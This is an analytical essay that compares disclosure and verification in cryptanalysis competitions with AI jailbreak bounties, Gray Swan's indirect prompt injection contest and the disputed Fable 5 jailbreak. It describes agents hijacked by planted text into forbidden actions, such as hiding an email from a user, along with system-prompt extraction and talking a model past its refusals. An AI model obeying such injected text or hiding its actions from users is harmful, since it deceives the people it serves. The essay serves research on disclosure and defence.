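IBM developed DES in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the US government made it a standard in 1977. The cipher's strength depends heavily on eight tables, called S-boxes, that replace small groups of bits with others. IBM published the tables but did not fully explain how it had chosen them.

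It had chosen them to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack nobody had described in public. The attacker encrypts many pairs of plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and follows how the difference spreads from round to round. With badly chosen tables, some differences appear near the end far more often than they would by chance. The attacker guesses part of the last round's key, undoes that round for every pair, and counts how often the expected difference appears. The right guess produces it more often than the wrong ones.

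Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. It easily broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, but did surprisingly badly against DES. Their attack on full DES, two years later, needed 2^47 plaintexts chosen by the attacker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, confirmed that his team had known about the method by 1974. He wrote that they had kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because explaining the cipher's substitution tables would have revealed a technique that worked on many other ciphers and would have weakened the United States' lead in cryptography.

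The secrecy worked for about fifteen years, but it harmed people outside it, such as the designers of FEAL, who built a cipher without knowing about the most important attack of the day. It also hurt the reputation of DES, because critics suspected that the unexplained tables hid a trapdoor. They were wrong, since the tables were much stronger than random ones would have been, but the critics had no way of finding this out.

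The same critics were right that the key was too short. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. Officials disputed that the cipher was exploitable. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days. Bernstein blames such denials for delaying stronger ciphers by decades. In 1980 much the same people were reassuring outsiders about both the tables and the key, and they were right only about the tables.

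Secret expertise also had gaps. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different method that the DES tables resisted less well. His best attack needed about 2^43 plaintexts, which the attacker didn't have to choose. A wider group of analysts might have found the method sooner, though nobody can prove it.

NIST made SHA-3 entrants justify their constants, but it lost trust again over Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator in one of its standards. Many cryptographers believe the NSA designed the generator with a trapdoor. In response, NIST's advisory committee strongly encouraged the agency in 2014 to develop standards through open competitions where appropriate, as Bernstein recounts at the start of his survey of competitions.

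### What a bounty hunter may say

Suppose that a participant in Anthropic's private bounty finds a universal jailbreak and reports it. Anthropic decides by its own criteria whether to pay. Anthropic allows the participant to tell other people that the programme exists and that they took part in it. Without permission, they may not reveal:

- any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed
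- the test questions
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards
- information about the models under test
- the names of other participants

Anthropic may use, store, share or publish everything a participant submits, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. It could describe the jailbreak in a research paper and call it minor, and a participant who disagreed would need Anthropic's consent before publishing the evidence. CAESAR's organisers, by contrast, expected designers to argue with their critics in public.

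The terms have a safety purpose. The test questions concern biological threats, and publishing them would show what Anthropic considers most dangerous. A description of the classifiers would help later attackers. Anthropic also wants the programme to become the one legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public, and people may report more readily to a company they trust to handle the details carefully.

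The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A completion is the model's answer, so participants had to keep failed attempts private as well as successful ones. Someone who spent a month trying to break the safeguards and failed couldn't publish the attempts as evidence that they worked. A participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a report also couldn't show anyone the correspondence. OpenAI still required a non-disclosure agreement when it made the bounty permanent in July 2026.

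A bounty's nondisclosure agreement binds only the people who sign it. An outsider who finds the same jailbreak can publish it immediately, at the risk of losing their account, while a participant who reported it must stay silent even when others are discussing it online. Developers could fix this by releasing participants from the agreement once another source has made the jailbreak public.

### The arena's middle course

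Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The organisers neither published all of them nor kept them all to themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes four levels of access:

| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The software for running the tests, and 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model |
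| Anyone who asks | An evaluation on the full benchmark of 2,679 selected attacks |
| Developers who took part as partners | All attacks on their own models and on models with public weights |
| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart | All the contest data |

Evaluation on request is a clever compromise because it lets the team behind a new defence find out how well it performs against thousands of real attacks without receiving them. The team still has to trust Gray Swan to run the test properly, whereas a cryptanalyst with a published cipher doesn't have to trust anyone else to run the test.

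The organisers chose the 95 public attacks, about 1% of the successful ones, because none worked on any closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private. This makes them fairly safe to release but a poor guide to how closed models fail. A researcher who studied only these attacks would see none of the most important techniques, including the universal strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

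The rule that each developer sees the attacks on its own products also works poorly for attacks that succeed on several models. If a contestant uses an attack on only one company's model, only that company receives the data, even though the same text might hijack a rival's agent. The government institutes can see the whole collection and could warn the rival. A cipher's users don't need anyone to pass on a warning, because they can all read the published paper.

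### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

Cryptographers publish attacks even on designs already in service. Wang's team announced its attack on SHA-1 when SHA-1 was a government standard in wide use, and the biclique attack on AES appeared ten years after AES became a government standard. The most common defence of AI secrecy is that AI models already have customers, whereas NIST's candidates weren't protecting anything while people attacked them. This difference explains why NIST could be so relaxed about disclosure during the competitions, but not why cryptographers go on publishing after a design enters service.

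Both were safe to publish because nobody could carry them out at the time. Twelve years passed before researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced an actual SHA-1 collision in 2017. They announced it at once, showed two documents with the same digest, and held back the code for making more such pairs for 90 days. So cryptographers become cautious too once an attack is practical. But a jailbreak is usually practical from the first day. A reader can paste it into a chatbot without understanding it, so a long interval between the paper and the first real attack is unlikely.

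Dangerous content is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it justifies less secrecy than the agreements require. A working attack on a cipher reveals messages or a key, whereas a working biological jailbreak produces an answer that could remain dangerous long after the developer has blocked the prompt. A researcher can often describe the method and leave out the answer. Most prompt injections have no dangerous answer to remove, even when they could harm the user. One of Gray Swan's scenarios involves getting an email assistant to mark an important message as read and leave it out of its summary, which could lose the user a contract.

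Some jailbreaks take a long time to fix, as developers also point out, and a quick patch may block one wording and miss the next. Eleven of the old jailbreaks that 0DIN tried on Claude Fable 5, a new model, still worked. But a hosted model is much easier to change than a cipher built into millions of devices, so if slow repairs were enough to justify secrecy, cryptographers would have more reason for it than AI companies.

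Secrecy also becomes less useful over time, because somebody else may find the same jailbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance each month that an outsider discovers it independently. The chance that someone has found it is 27% after three months (1 − 0.9^3), 72% after a year and 92% after two. A company that can repair the flaw in three months gets most of the benefit of secrecy from a three-month delay. If it still has no repair after two years, an outsider has probably found the flaw, and users would be better off knowing about it.

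The real rate is unknown and surely varies from one jailbreak to another, but simultaneous discovery does happen. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, four entrants got past all eight questions within two days of one another, although they didn't all use the same technique.

Together, these reasons justify a delay, and sometimes a permanent ban on publishing dangerous answers. They don't justify stopping a researcher from describing in general terms a jailbreak that the developer fixed a year ago, or from saying that the developer refused to fix one. A company worried that small changes could make an old jailbreak work again could keep the exact wording confidential and still let the researcher describe the type of attack, the model, the date and the result.

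### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems

Software security has long used an intermediate arrangement called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately, gives it a fixed time to repair the flaw (often 90 days), and then publishes. AI researchers have followed the same practice without a contract. In July 2023, a team that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini discovered that an odd prompt could make ChatGPT repeat passages of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

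They had no guarantee that OpenAI would tolerate this. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service discourage such work, because the rules that forbid misuse also forbid much of what a safety researcher has to do. Someone who tests whether a model will give dangerous advice must ask for dangerous advice. The company may close the account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments:

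- a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws
- a technical safe harbour, meaning protection from account suspension for the same people

A criminal can claim to be a researcher. A legal promise still creates little risk, because it protects only good-faith work and a court can examine what the person did. Protecting researchers from suspension is harder, because the company has to decide quickly whether a stream of alarming requests is research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help vet researchers, so that the company would not be the only one choosing its critics. They found existing researcher access schemes inadequate, partly because the company selects the participants.

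Their second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), moved from protecting researchers to handling the flaws they find. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, which would give developers the details they need to reproduce a problem. It also called for disclosure programmes that cover much more than jailbreaks for a few types of weapon, and for better ways to send a report to everyone the flaw affects. A flaw in one model may also exist in competitors' models and in hundreds of products that other companies have built on that model, and an individual researcher can't be expected to contact them all. A central body could contact them, and would also have solved the problem of attacks that carry over between models in Gray Swan's contest.

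Developers have since adopted the parts of this that leave them in control. OpenAI's public programme accepts reports of some safety flaws other than jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum's rating scale could make reports easier to compare. The private bounties authorise attacks on the models, but only by accepted participants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The 2024 proposal would have protected independent researchers who published their findings. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's published summary includes a date after which participants may speak freely. In coordinated disclosure, that deadline is what puts pressure on a company to fix the flaw.

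A developer that wanted to go further could apply the 90-day rule to jailbreaks it has fixed and ask an outside body to settle requests for a longer delay. The developer would probably face some embarrassment, and it would have to check drafts carefully for dangerous content. But it would attract some of the academics who now stay away because they can't publish.

### AI companies with attacks on cryptography

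In 2026 AI companies had to decide for themselves who could learn of a break, as cryptographers do, because their models had begun to find attacks on cryptography. They published less as the targets became more important.

| Announced | Target | Already in use? | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | HAWK, a candidate for a signature standard | No | A report on the attack |
| 30 November | Structured lattices, the mathematics behind two new NIST standards | Yes, but the attack is far too expensive to use | Four papers, after a private review |
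| 5 December | Unnamed cryptography that protects the internet | Yes | A statement that weaknesses exist |

Disclosure of the HAWK break followed the pattern of the NIST competitions. Anthropic published the result, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*. Nobody was relying on HAWK, so publication harmed no users.

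The lattice papers concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's models had found a quantum method that beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. In November the company sent drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. News of this got out before the papers were published. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes days of rumours, including an article in *Nature* on 26 November that speculated about a devastating breakthrough.

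In one leak, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a digest of its title on 29 November. A digest hides its input only if nobody can guess the input, and a paper's title is made of ordinary technical words. Someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to the blogger thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic released the papers that evening.

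The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the delay a failed attempt at responsible disclosure and said it had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel mostly blames the people who speculated instead of waiting. Glazer has a point about this result, since the attack threatened nobody and immediate publication would have ended the rumours. But Anthropic could only be confident that the attack was harmless after competent people had checked, and they needed to see the drafts to do so. A shorter review, with a publication date announced in advance, might have satisfied both critics.

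The cryptographers who assessed the papers belong to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. The group advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. In a statement released the same day as the papers, the group told users to keep moving to the new standards, and anyone who doubted this advice could read the proofs.

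Only a small group of people can do that with the weaknesses announced five days later. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share them, and that both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

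The government had known for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent. The companies believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company paused.

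Accounts of the request differ. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request to confine the research to small teams that would work closely with the agency. A suspension would make it less likely that anyone finds a break, whereas using small teams would only limit who learns of it.

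Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, insists on that distinction. She supports responsible disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research, because rivals may make the same discoveries (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography. Her argument is still good, and the joint statement supports it, since two companies found weaknesses separately and a third was making progress.

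This clearly resembles what happened with DES. The NSA again knows of an attack that the public doesn't, and the companies that found it are again keeping the details private in consultation with the government. The public is better off in one important respect, because users in 2026 have been told that something is wrong and what to replace it with, while DES users were told that their cipher was fine. Users don't need to know how the attack works to follow that advice.

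Outsiders need to know how urgently to respond to the discovery, and for that they have to rely on what the companies and governments tell them. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and saw no immediate danger. His statement is useful, but it comes from another government agency and includes nothing an outsider can check. A hospital with old equipment can't tell whether to spend its budget on new cryptography in 2027 or 2030. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, had warned in November that uncertainty about what AI can do to common systems makes it harder to decide which ones to trust and may cause needless changes.

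Silence about a break also leaves room for false claims. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli pretended that someone had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently, which would break much of the internet's cryptography. OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it.

Naming the algorithms would be risky because it would tell hostile researchers where to look, and replacing them will take years. But people can still narrow down which algorithms are affected without being given the names. The statement rules out the post-quantum standards, and anyone can watch which systems large companies hurry to replace. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve method. That doesn't prove P-256 is affected, since it was due for replacement anyway, but an intelligence agency will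 certainly have noticed.

Withholding the methods for now is therefore reasonable, but the companies could do more to make their claims credible. CIRG has urged AI developers to report which systems they attacked, which resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The companies could share this list with a few independent cryptographers while keeping the attacks secret. The joint statement mentions no review by anyone outside the companies and government. CIRG's members could read the proofs under an embargo and state publicly how much computation the attacks need. The companies could also set a date for publishing the rest once the most important systems have migrated.

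## Checking a claimed break

The organisers of a cryptanalysis competition may need anything from a few seconds to several years to check a claimed break, depending on what the attackers can show. AI developers can often rerun a reported jailbreak the same day, but they may still disagree with its finder about whether it worked.

### A collision that anyone can check

SHAMATA was one of the fastest of the 51 designs that NIST accepted for the first round of the SHA-3 competition. It reads a message in 16-byte blocks, mixes each block into several places in a large internal state, and scrambles the state with rounds borrowed from AES. *Practical Collisions for SHAMATA-256* (Indesteege, Mendel and colleagues, 2009) printed two different messages with the same 256-bit digest.

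Each message is 416 bytes long, which makes 26 blocks. Thirteen of the blocks are the same in both messages. In the other thirteen every bit is inverted, so where one message has the byte 7f, the other has 80. Checking the collision takes three steps:

1. Get the reference program that SHAMATA's designers submitted to NIST.
2. Enter the two messages and confirm that they differ.
3. Hash both and compare the results. Each digest should begin 6ea3b1a1 and end e34c1a2a.

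Hashing both messages takes a few millionths of a second at the speed the designers quoted. Finding the messages took 256 jobs of about five minutes each, or roughly 21 hours of computing.

The attackers exploited the way SHAMATA handles differences between messages. If two blocks differ in the same way in every byte, most of its mixing steps pass the difference on unchanged. The lookup table in the AES round normally destroys this pattern, but preserves it for a few input values. The attackers chose their message blocks so that the table always received such values. This took little computation except at the first pair of differing blocks, which had to meet two sets of conditions. Trial and error would have taken about 2^96 attempts there. The attackers cut the work to about 2^40 by guessing a few bytes at a time and discarding inconsistent guesses, compared with 2^128 for brute force.

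Anyone can confirm the result by checking the two messages, including a sceptic who doesn't understand the explanation or thinks it is nonsense.

### Attacks too expensive to run

Indesteege and colleagues also describe an attack on SHAMATA-512, the version with a 512-bit digest. It takes about 2^110 steps, far fewer than the 2^256 that brute force needs, but a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 41 million years to finish. The paper therefore can't include a collision, and other cryptographers have to check its argument instead.

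Readers can test much of the claimed attack on SHAMATA-512 by experiment. SHAMATA-512 uses two AES rounds where SHAMATA-256 uses one, so the smaller version works as a reduced-round model of the larger one, and the printed SHAMATA-256 collision shows that the general method is sound. The larger attack takes far more computation because the difference must pass through two rounds instead of one. The 16 bytes involved fall into four independent columns of four bytes. According to the attackers, only 22 of the 2^32 possible values of a column let the difference through, which a reader can check by trying all 4.3 billion on an ordinary computer. The chance that all four columns have suitable values is (22/2^32)^4, or about 2^−110, so the attack needs about 2^110 attempts. Readers then have to trust only that the tested parts fit together as described.

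The designers of EnRUPT, another first-round candidate, got an argument of this kind wrong. They had considered a similar attack and concluded that it didn't apply, but Indesteege and Preneel showed in *Practical Collisions for EnRUPT* what they had overlooked. To find a collision in EnRUPT-256, an attacker has to satisfy five main groups of conditions. Satisfying them all at once would take about 2^149 trials, more than brute force. But an attacker can satisfy one group, keep that part of the message, and move on to the next, so the trials for each group add up instead of multiplying, and the total is about 2^37.

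Indesteege and Preneel claimed practical attacks on all seven versions of EnRUPT and printed a collision for one. That example made the other six claims much easier to believe, because all seven attacks used the same method. The designers responded by proposing at least twice as many scrambling steps between one piece of the message and the next. Indesteege and Preneel tried their method on the strengthened design and could no longer beat brute force, though they warned that a better attack of the same type might.

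### The XSL dispute over AES

Some claims would take too much computation to demonstrate and are too vague to check by reading. The best-known example is XSL, an attack on AES. Courtois and Pieprzyk first posted the paper describing it, *Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers with Overdefined Systems of Equations*, in April 2002 and had revised it nine times by November.

The XSL attack started from the correct observation that finding an AES key is equivalent to solving a large system of equations, with 8,000 equations and 1,600 unknown bits for a 128-bit key. The system is hard to solve because the equations contain products of unknowns. One method, linearisation, treats each product as a new unknown and solves the system with ordinary algebra, but it works only if there are about as many independent equations as unknowns. XSL was supposed to produce the extra equations needed by multiplying the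 existing ones by carefully chosen products of unknowns.

A tiny example shows what can go wrong. Take two unknown bits, x and y, and let 1 + 1 = 0, as usual in arithmetic with bits:

- xy + x = 1
- xy + y = 0
- x + y = 1

Linearisation treats xy as a third unknown, so it needs three independent equations to find the answer. Here it has only two, because the third equation is the sum of the first two. For AES, nobody knew how many of the new equations would be independent, and the system was far too large to try.

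XSL would have beaten brute force against AES with 256-bit keys, according to the original estimates. Sean Murphy and Matt Robshaw then found a simpler set of equations for AES, which XSL could use to find a 128-bit key in about 2^100 operations if it worked as predicted. Yet in the version of their paper presented at Asiacrypt 2002, Courtois and Pieprzyk (2002) conceded that the attack described there always took more work than exhaustive search against Rijndael, although it seemed to break 256-bit Serpent marginally. In the abstract of a 2003 talk, listed in Université de Rennes 1's *Séminaire de Cryptographie*, Courtois still called AES extremely weak in one respect.

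In *An Analysis of the XSL Algorithm* (2005), Cid and Leurent first had to decide what the method was, because it had several versions and the descriptions were ambiguous. They then found a basic flaw. The lookup table is the only part of AES that isn't linear, so an attack has to use the table's equations to succeed, but XSL's rules about which products to multiply by made this impossible. As published, the method in effect ignored the table, and no amount of extra computing would have solved the system. Cid and Leurent suggested a repair, but concluded that XSL in its existing form was not an efficient way to attack AES. In 2007 Chu-Wee Lim and Khoongming Khoo also concluded that the attack could not work as presented.

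The dispute took about five years to settle, and was settled by finding an error in the argument. An experiment would have been quicker if one had been possible. Cid and Leurent illustrated their analysis with a toy version of AES that has three rounds and a 4-bit block, but noted that the systems of equations XSL generates are hard to handle even for small examples. In the meantime, users had to decide whether to abandon a new standard because of an attack that nobody could demonstrate. They rightly kept AES. The result rules out XSL as published, but not every possible way of solving the equations.

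### How the injection contest checks an attack

Checking an attack on an AI system looks easier, because the organiser can simply run it. The organiser still needs a rule for deciding whether the result counts as a success. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest has one of the best-documented procedures, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* sets out in full:

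1. The contestant writes text for a fixed place in a web page, file or message, and watches how the agent responds.
2. If the attack seems to have worked, the contestant submits it for judging. Contestants did this with about a quarter of their attempts.
3. A program checks whether the agent took the forbidden action. Depending on the scenario, it looks for a call to a particular tool with particular details, a command, a change to a file, or a click on a certain button.
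4. An AI model reads the agent's final turn and scores it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 for each. One criterion is whether the reply hides the attack from the user.

Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both the program and the model as checks, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the model. The judges accepted about one submission in eight.

The program is more reliable than the model because it looks for a specific event, though it can miss an agent that does the same damage in an unexpected way. The model's task is harder because the score can depend on the agent's tone. In one coding scenario, an agent that runs the harmful command should score 7 or 8 if it sounds confident, but only 4 to 6 if it sounds slightly uncertain. The pass mark is 7, so only the confident agent would count as a successful break. The organisers chose that mark from experience in earlier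 contests and did not tune it on the new data.

This choice greatly affects the published results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also satisfied the model judge, so its official attack success rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took the forbidden action roughly four times as often as its official rate of 0.5%. The stricter rule is reasonable for measuring hidden attacks, since a user who reads about a strange payment may be able to cancel it. The program's results alone are a better measure of how often an agent does harm.

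The organisers removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the model judge saw it. This is a sensible precaution, because text that can hijack an agent might also hijack the judge. But many contestants dictated the agent's reply word for word, so the judge still read sentences an attacker had written.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

A hash function always gives the same digest for the same message, but a chatbot's output is partly random. A prompt that succeeds once may therefore fail when the developer tries it later, even if nothing has changed.

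After the contest, Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks, including on the models they had originally beaten. At least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models, and some of the weaker models had similar rates, so as many as half of the attacks the judges had accepted could fail on a second attempt. The organisers judged each attack only once during the contest because of the volume, and they acknowledge that several runs would be more reliable.

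Contests also select for luck. If an attack works 5% of the time, a contestant who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20) and will naturally submit a successful attempt. If the organiser reruns the attack once, it will probably fail, making an honest report of a real attack look false.

A single failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a report. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. OpenAI's public bounty deals with this by requiring that an agent hijack succeed in at least half of attempts. The fairness of that rule depends on the number of reruns. The table shows the chance that an attack will meet the 50% threshold.

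| True success rate | 10 reruns | 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99.9% |

With ten reruns, about one in seven attacks with a true success rate of 30% would wrongly earn a reward. A hundred reruns distinguish a 30% rate from a 70% rate almost perfectly, although an attack right on the threshold still has about an even chance of passing. Automated reruns are cheap, so a developer has little reason to stop at ten.

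A threshold also discards useful information. A malicious email with a 5% success rate would still produce about 50 victims if an attacker sent it to 1,000 people. A developer should record the measured rate, the number of reruns and the exact version of the system, even when an attack is too unreliable to earn a reward.

### Tone, content and private rubrics

A program can detect a forbidden payment, but a person or an AI model has to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help anyone. A jailbroken model may give a confident, well-organised answer that leaves out the one step that matters or gets it wrong. A judge that mainly looks for refusals will count this as a success. It may also miss a real break if the model apologises before giving the dangerous details.

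Even a small rate of judging errors can ruin the results for a strong system, where successes are rare and developers most want an accurate figure. Suppose a judge recognises every real jailbreak but wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts. If 10 of 1,000 attempts on a strong system succeed, the judge will report those 10 and about 20 others, so two thirds of the reported breaks will be false. If 500 of 1,000 attempts on a weaker system succeed, the same judge will add only 10 false breaks, and the total will be nearly right.

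Gray Swan's injection contest avoided much of this problem, because in 39 of its 41 scenarios a program had to confirm the forbidden action. But its organisers gave no error rate for the model judge. They could have had people grade a random sample of the same replies, including rejected ones, and published how often the people and the model disagreed. Any contest that uses a model judge should do this and report false successes and missed successes separately.

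In the biology bounties, the developer grades answers against a private rubric and pays at its own discretion. The rubric has to be private because a list of what a good answer contains would help someone make a weapon. Using the rubric well takes expertise, since someone without training in biology can check whether an answer mentions each item but not whether the procedure would work. Even an expert may be unsure, and nobody should run the experiment to check.

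A participant whose entry fails can't tell whether the answer was wrong or the grader was. At OpenAI the developer saves up to $50,000 by saying no. Two precautions would make the decision easier to trust:

- Two experts could grade each serious entry separately, without knowing who sent it, and a third could settle disagreements. The developer could publish how often the first two agreed.
- The developer could publish a digest of the rubric when the bounty opens, after adding a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents. If a dispute arose, it could show the rubric and the string to an arbiter, who could confirm that nobody had changed the standard after seeing the entries.

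### The disputed Fable 5 jailbreak

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a jailbreaker known online as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" it. This claim was separate from the Amazon report that led to the export controls. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* gives the fullest account of both sides.

Pliny said he had used several AI agents together to get useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. As evidence, he posted screenshots and what he said was Fable 5's system prompt. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the most serious public allegation was that the model had given guidance on exploiting low-level software flaws. Anthropic had not confirmed that the system prompt was genuine. Even if it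 was, it would be weak evidence of a break, because Anthropic doesn't count revealing the system prompt as one.

A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company gave several reasons:

- Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic's strongest protections are separate classifiers, and these were still working.
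- Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs at all.
- The outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public.
- A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

Pliny and Anthropic were partly talking about different things. Pliny could have got past the model's refusals, as he said, while the classifiers still blocked the most dangerous answers, as Anthropic said. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated as fact that the restriction against helping with cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", so Anthropic's view of its safeguards did not persuade everyone.

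The factual questions should have been easier, but outsiders couldn't answer those either. A screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the text in it. Fable 5 automatically passes sensitive requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so an answer that appeared in a Fable 5 conversation might have come from Opus 4.8, although SecurityWeek doesn't report whether this is what Anthropic meant. Only Anthropic could check its records, so everyone else had to take its word. Its review of recent use might also have missed a jailbreak that had already got past the classifiers.

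Outsiders also had only three days to repeat the attack before Anthropic suspended Fable 5. The model came back with a new classifier, so a failed attempt in July would not have shown that Pliny's method had failed in June. If he had published every prompt and answer for others to judge, he might have spread the material the safeguards were meant to block.

Anthropic's account is plausible, and the company was best placed to know where the outputs came from. It was also defending a newly launched product. Pliny is well known for jailbreaking models, but he also stood to gain reputation from the claim. Without the records and the full outputs, an outsider had no good reason to side firmly with either.

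A developer could prevent disputes over whether a posted answer is authentic by attaching a digital signature to each answer, covering the text, the date and the name of the model that wrote it. Anyone could then check the signature without seeing the developer's records. Someone with the right expertise would still have to read the answer to judge whether it was dangerous.

### Who could check without publishing

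When a claim is too dangerous to publish, someone outside the two parties needs to see the evidence. Katie Moussouris did this with the Amazon report. In an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026), she says that Anthropic was not paying her. Her opinion was useful because she had read the document and could speak freely about it. But the company had chosen her, and one expert chosen by one side is unlikely to settle an argument with a government.

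Government institutes have more resources. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An institute that can find its own jailbreaks can also reproduce someone else's, and it can legally handle secret material.

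CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent process for checking reports of new jailbreaks. They would reproduce each jailbreak and variations on it, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity, and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk. Testing other companies' models is a particularly good idea, because a government laboratory's result would have been harder to dismiss as self-interested than Anthropic's own comparison in June.

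The weak point of the proposal is that CAISI and the NSA both have conflicts of interest. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions on Fable 5, so in that dispute it would have been checking evidence for its own department's decision. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and a technique for getting hacking help from a rival country's model is valuable to it only while the technique stays secret. Both would be better suited to reproducing attacks than to deciding what to disclose. Giving them control over disclosure would repeat the arrangement that kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about fifteen years.

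A neutral panel could make the public statement instead. Cryptographers already have a model for this in CIRG, the group of outside experts who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers. A panel for jailbreaks would also need biologists and people who know how to attack software. Neither the developer nor the finder should be able to choose its members alone. For a serious dispute, it would work roughly as follows:

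1. The developer stores a copy of the model and its safeguards as soon as the report arrives.
2. The finder gives the panel the exact prompts and the full answers, and the developer supplies its records of the conversations.
3. The panel reruns the attack many times on the stored copy.
4. Experts compare the answers with what public sources and other models provide.
5. The panel publishes the model version, the success rate and its view of the danger, but not the prompts or the answers.

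A panel would cost too much for routine reports, and developers would have to agree to it before a dispute began. Readers would also have to trust the panel, whereas nobody has to trust Indesteege and colleagues about SHAMATA. In Pliny's case, though, a panel could have established within days which model wrote the outputs and whether they contained anything dangerous. It could not have decided whether talking a model out of a refusal counts as a jailbreak unless Anthropic had published a definition before the launch.

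## Judging a target that nobody has broken

When a design wins a cryptanalysis competition, there is no successful attack on it to check. It may be secure, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. The same is true of an AI model that nobody jailbreaks during a bounty.

### How often a survivor fails

Bernstein estimates the risk with a simple model. Let p(M) be the probability that someone publishes a break of a new design within M months of its proposal, and p(∞) the probability that someone ever does. After 36 months, a design is in one of three states:

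- publicly broken, with probability p(36)
- breakable but not yet publicly broken, with probability p(∞) − p(36)
- secure, with probability 1 − p(∞)

A 36-month competition throws out the broken designs and, in the model, picks a winner at random from the rest. The rest have a total probability of 1 − p(36), so the winner is breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

Bernstein illustrates this with 1,000 imaginary designs. Cryptanalysts publicly break 100 of them within 36 months and another 10 by month 180. At 36 months, 900 designs are still unbroken, but at least 10 of those are breakable, so a winner chosen then has at least a 10/900 chance, or about 1.1%, of being breakable. The chance could be higher, since some breaks may take more than 180 months. He asks why cryptographers worry about a user picking a weak key with probability 2^−64 but not about a 1% chance that a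 competition chooses a breakable winner.

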